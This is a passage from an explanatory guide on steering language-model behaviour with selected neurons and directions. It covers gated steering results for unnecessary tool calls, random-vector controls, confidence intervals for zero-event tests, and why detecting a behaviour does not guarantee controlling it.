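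To correct errors, they averaged the selected neurons' outputs over correct and failed prompts, then added the difference between the two averages in each layer. This combines the two kinds of intervention, because the neurons supply the directions. In Qwen3-4B, moderate steering reduced the rate of tool calls from 53.4% to 11.4% on prompts where no tool was available. With random neurons, the same procedure gave a rate of 58.0%. Steering in either direction had no effect on wrong arguments, although the detectors identified them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

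Steering every prompt also suppressed calls that the model needed to make. Ke and colleagues therefore added a gate, which steers only when a detector predicts a failure. These are their results for Qwen3-4B with a stronger push:

| Condition | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls when a tool is required |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Suppress calls on every prompt | 0.6% | 51.1% |
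| Gate with the real directions | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Shuffled gate | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Real gate with random vectors | 5.6% | 80.0% |

The shuffled gate steers the same number of prompts, but the wrong ones, and its poor results show that the timing matters. The random vectors came closer to matching the real directions. They removed most of the unnecessary calls, and the real directions gained only 5 more correct calls out of 45. But in Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors did not reduce unnecessary calls, while the real directions more than halved them.

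Testing only one random set of neurons can also be misleading. When Ke and colleagues repeated the ungated test with five random sets, unnecessary calls averaged 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, compared with 0.6% for the selected neurons.

The chatbot has a similar problem, because pushing harder against hedging also removes justified doubt. If no strength reduces needless hedging while preserving justified doubt, the researcher could train a detector for settled questions and apply the edit only when it detects one. The detector is worth keeping only if it gives better results than a control that shuffles its decisions across questions.

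### Confirm on enough new prompts

The researcher now fixes every setting and uses the last set of questions once. A small set can make an edit look perfect. Liu and colleagues' ablation of 20 neurons, for example, left 0 capitulations in 30 conversations. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

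(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The true rate could therefore be almost 10%. If all n results are clean, the upper limit is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 prompts and 1% for 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this calculation and warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

The usual formula for standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the observed rate is zero because it gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. For 0 out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%, slightly wider than a one-sided interval because it allows for error on both sides. Ten rewordings of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions.

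The researcher should test both edits on the same questions and compare them on those where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 200 questions with settled answers, the model hedges on 32 only when the neurons are ablated and on 20 only when the direction is subtracted. Subtracting the direction leaves 12 fewer hedged answers, a difference of 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero. The researcher should then choose based on side effects or test more questions.

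### When to use neither

Neither intervention is worth using if an instruction works as well, if random edits have the same effect, or if every strength that changes the behaviour also breaks the agreed limits. Good detection is not a reason to continue, because a direction can detect a behaviour without reliably controlling it. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions that detected empathy in a model's internal state, but ablating or adding them at every layer gave at most partial control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated fake from real cases perfectly, but the direction that changed the model's behaviour separated them poorly, with an AUC of about 0.7.

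The detector may still be useful. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found signs of medical errors that steering could not correct. Its detector's confidence about a case had almost no correlation (−0.002) with how much steering helped, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The paper instead uses the signal to decide when the model should decline to answer. For the chatbot, a detector could flag needlessly hedged replies and ask the model to rewrite them, without changing any neuron or direction.
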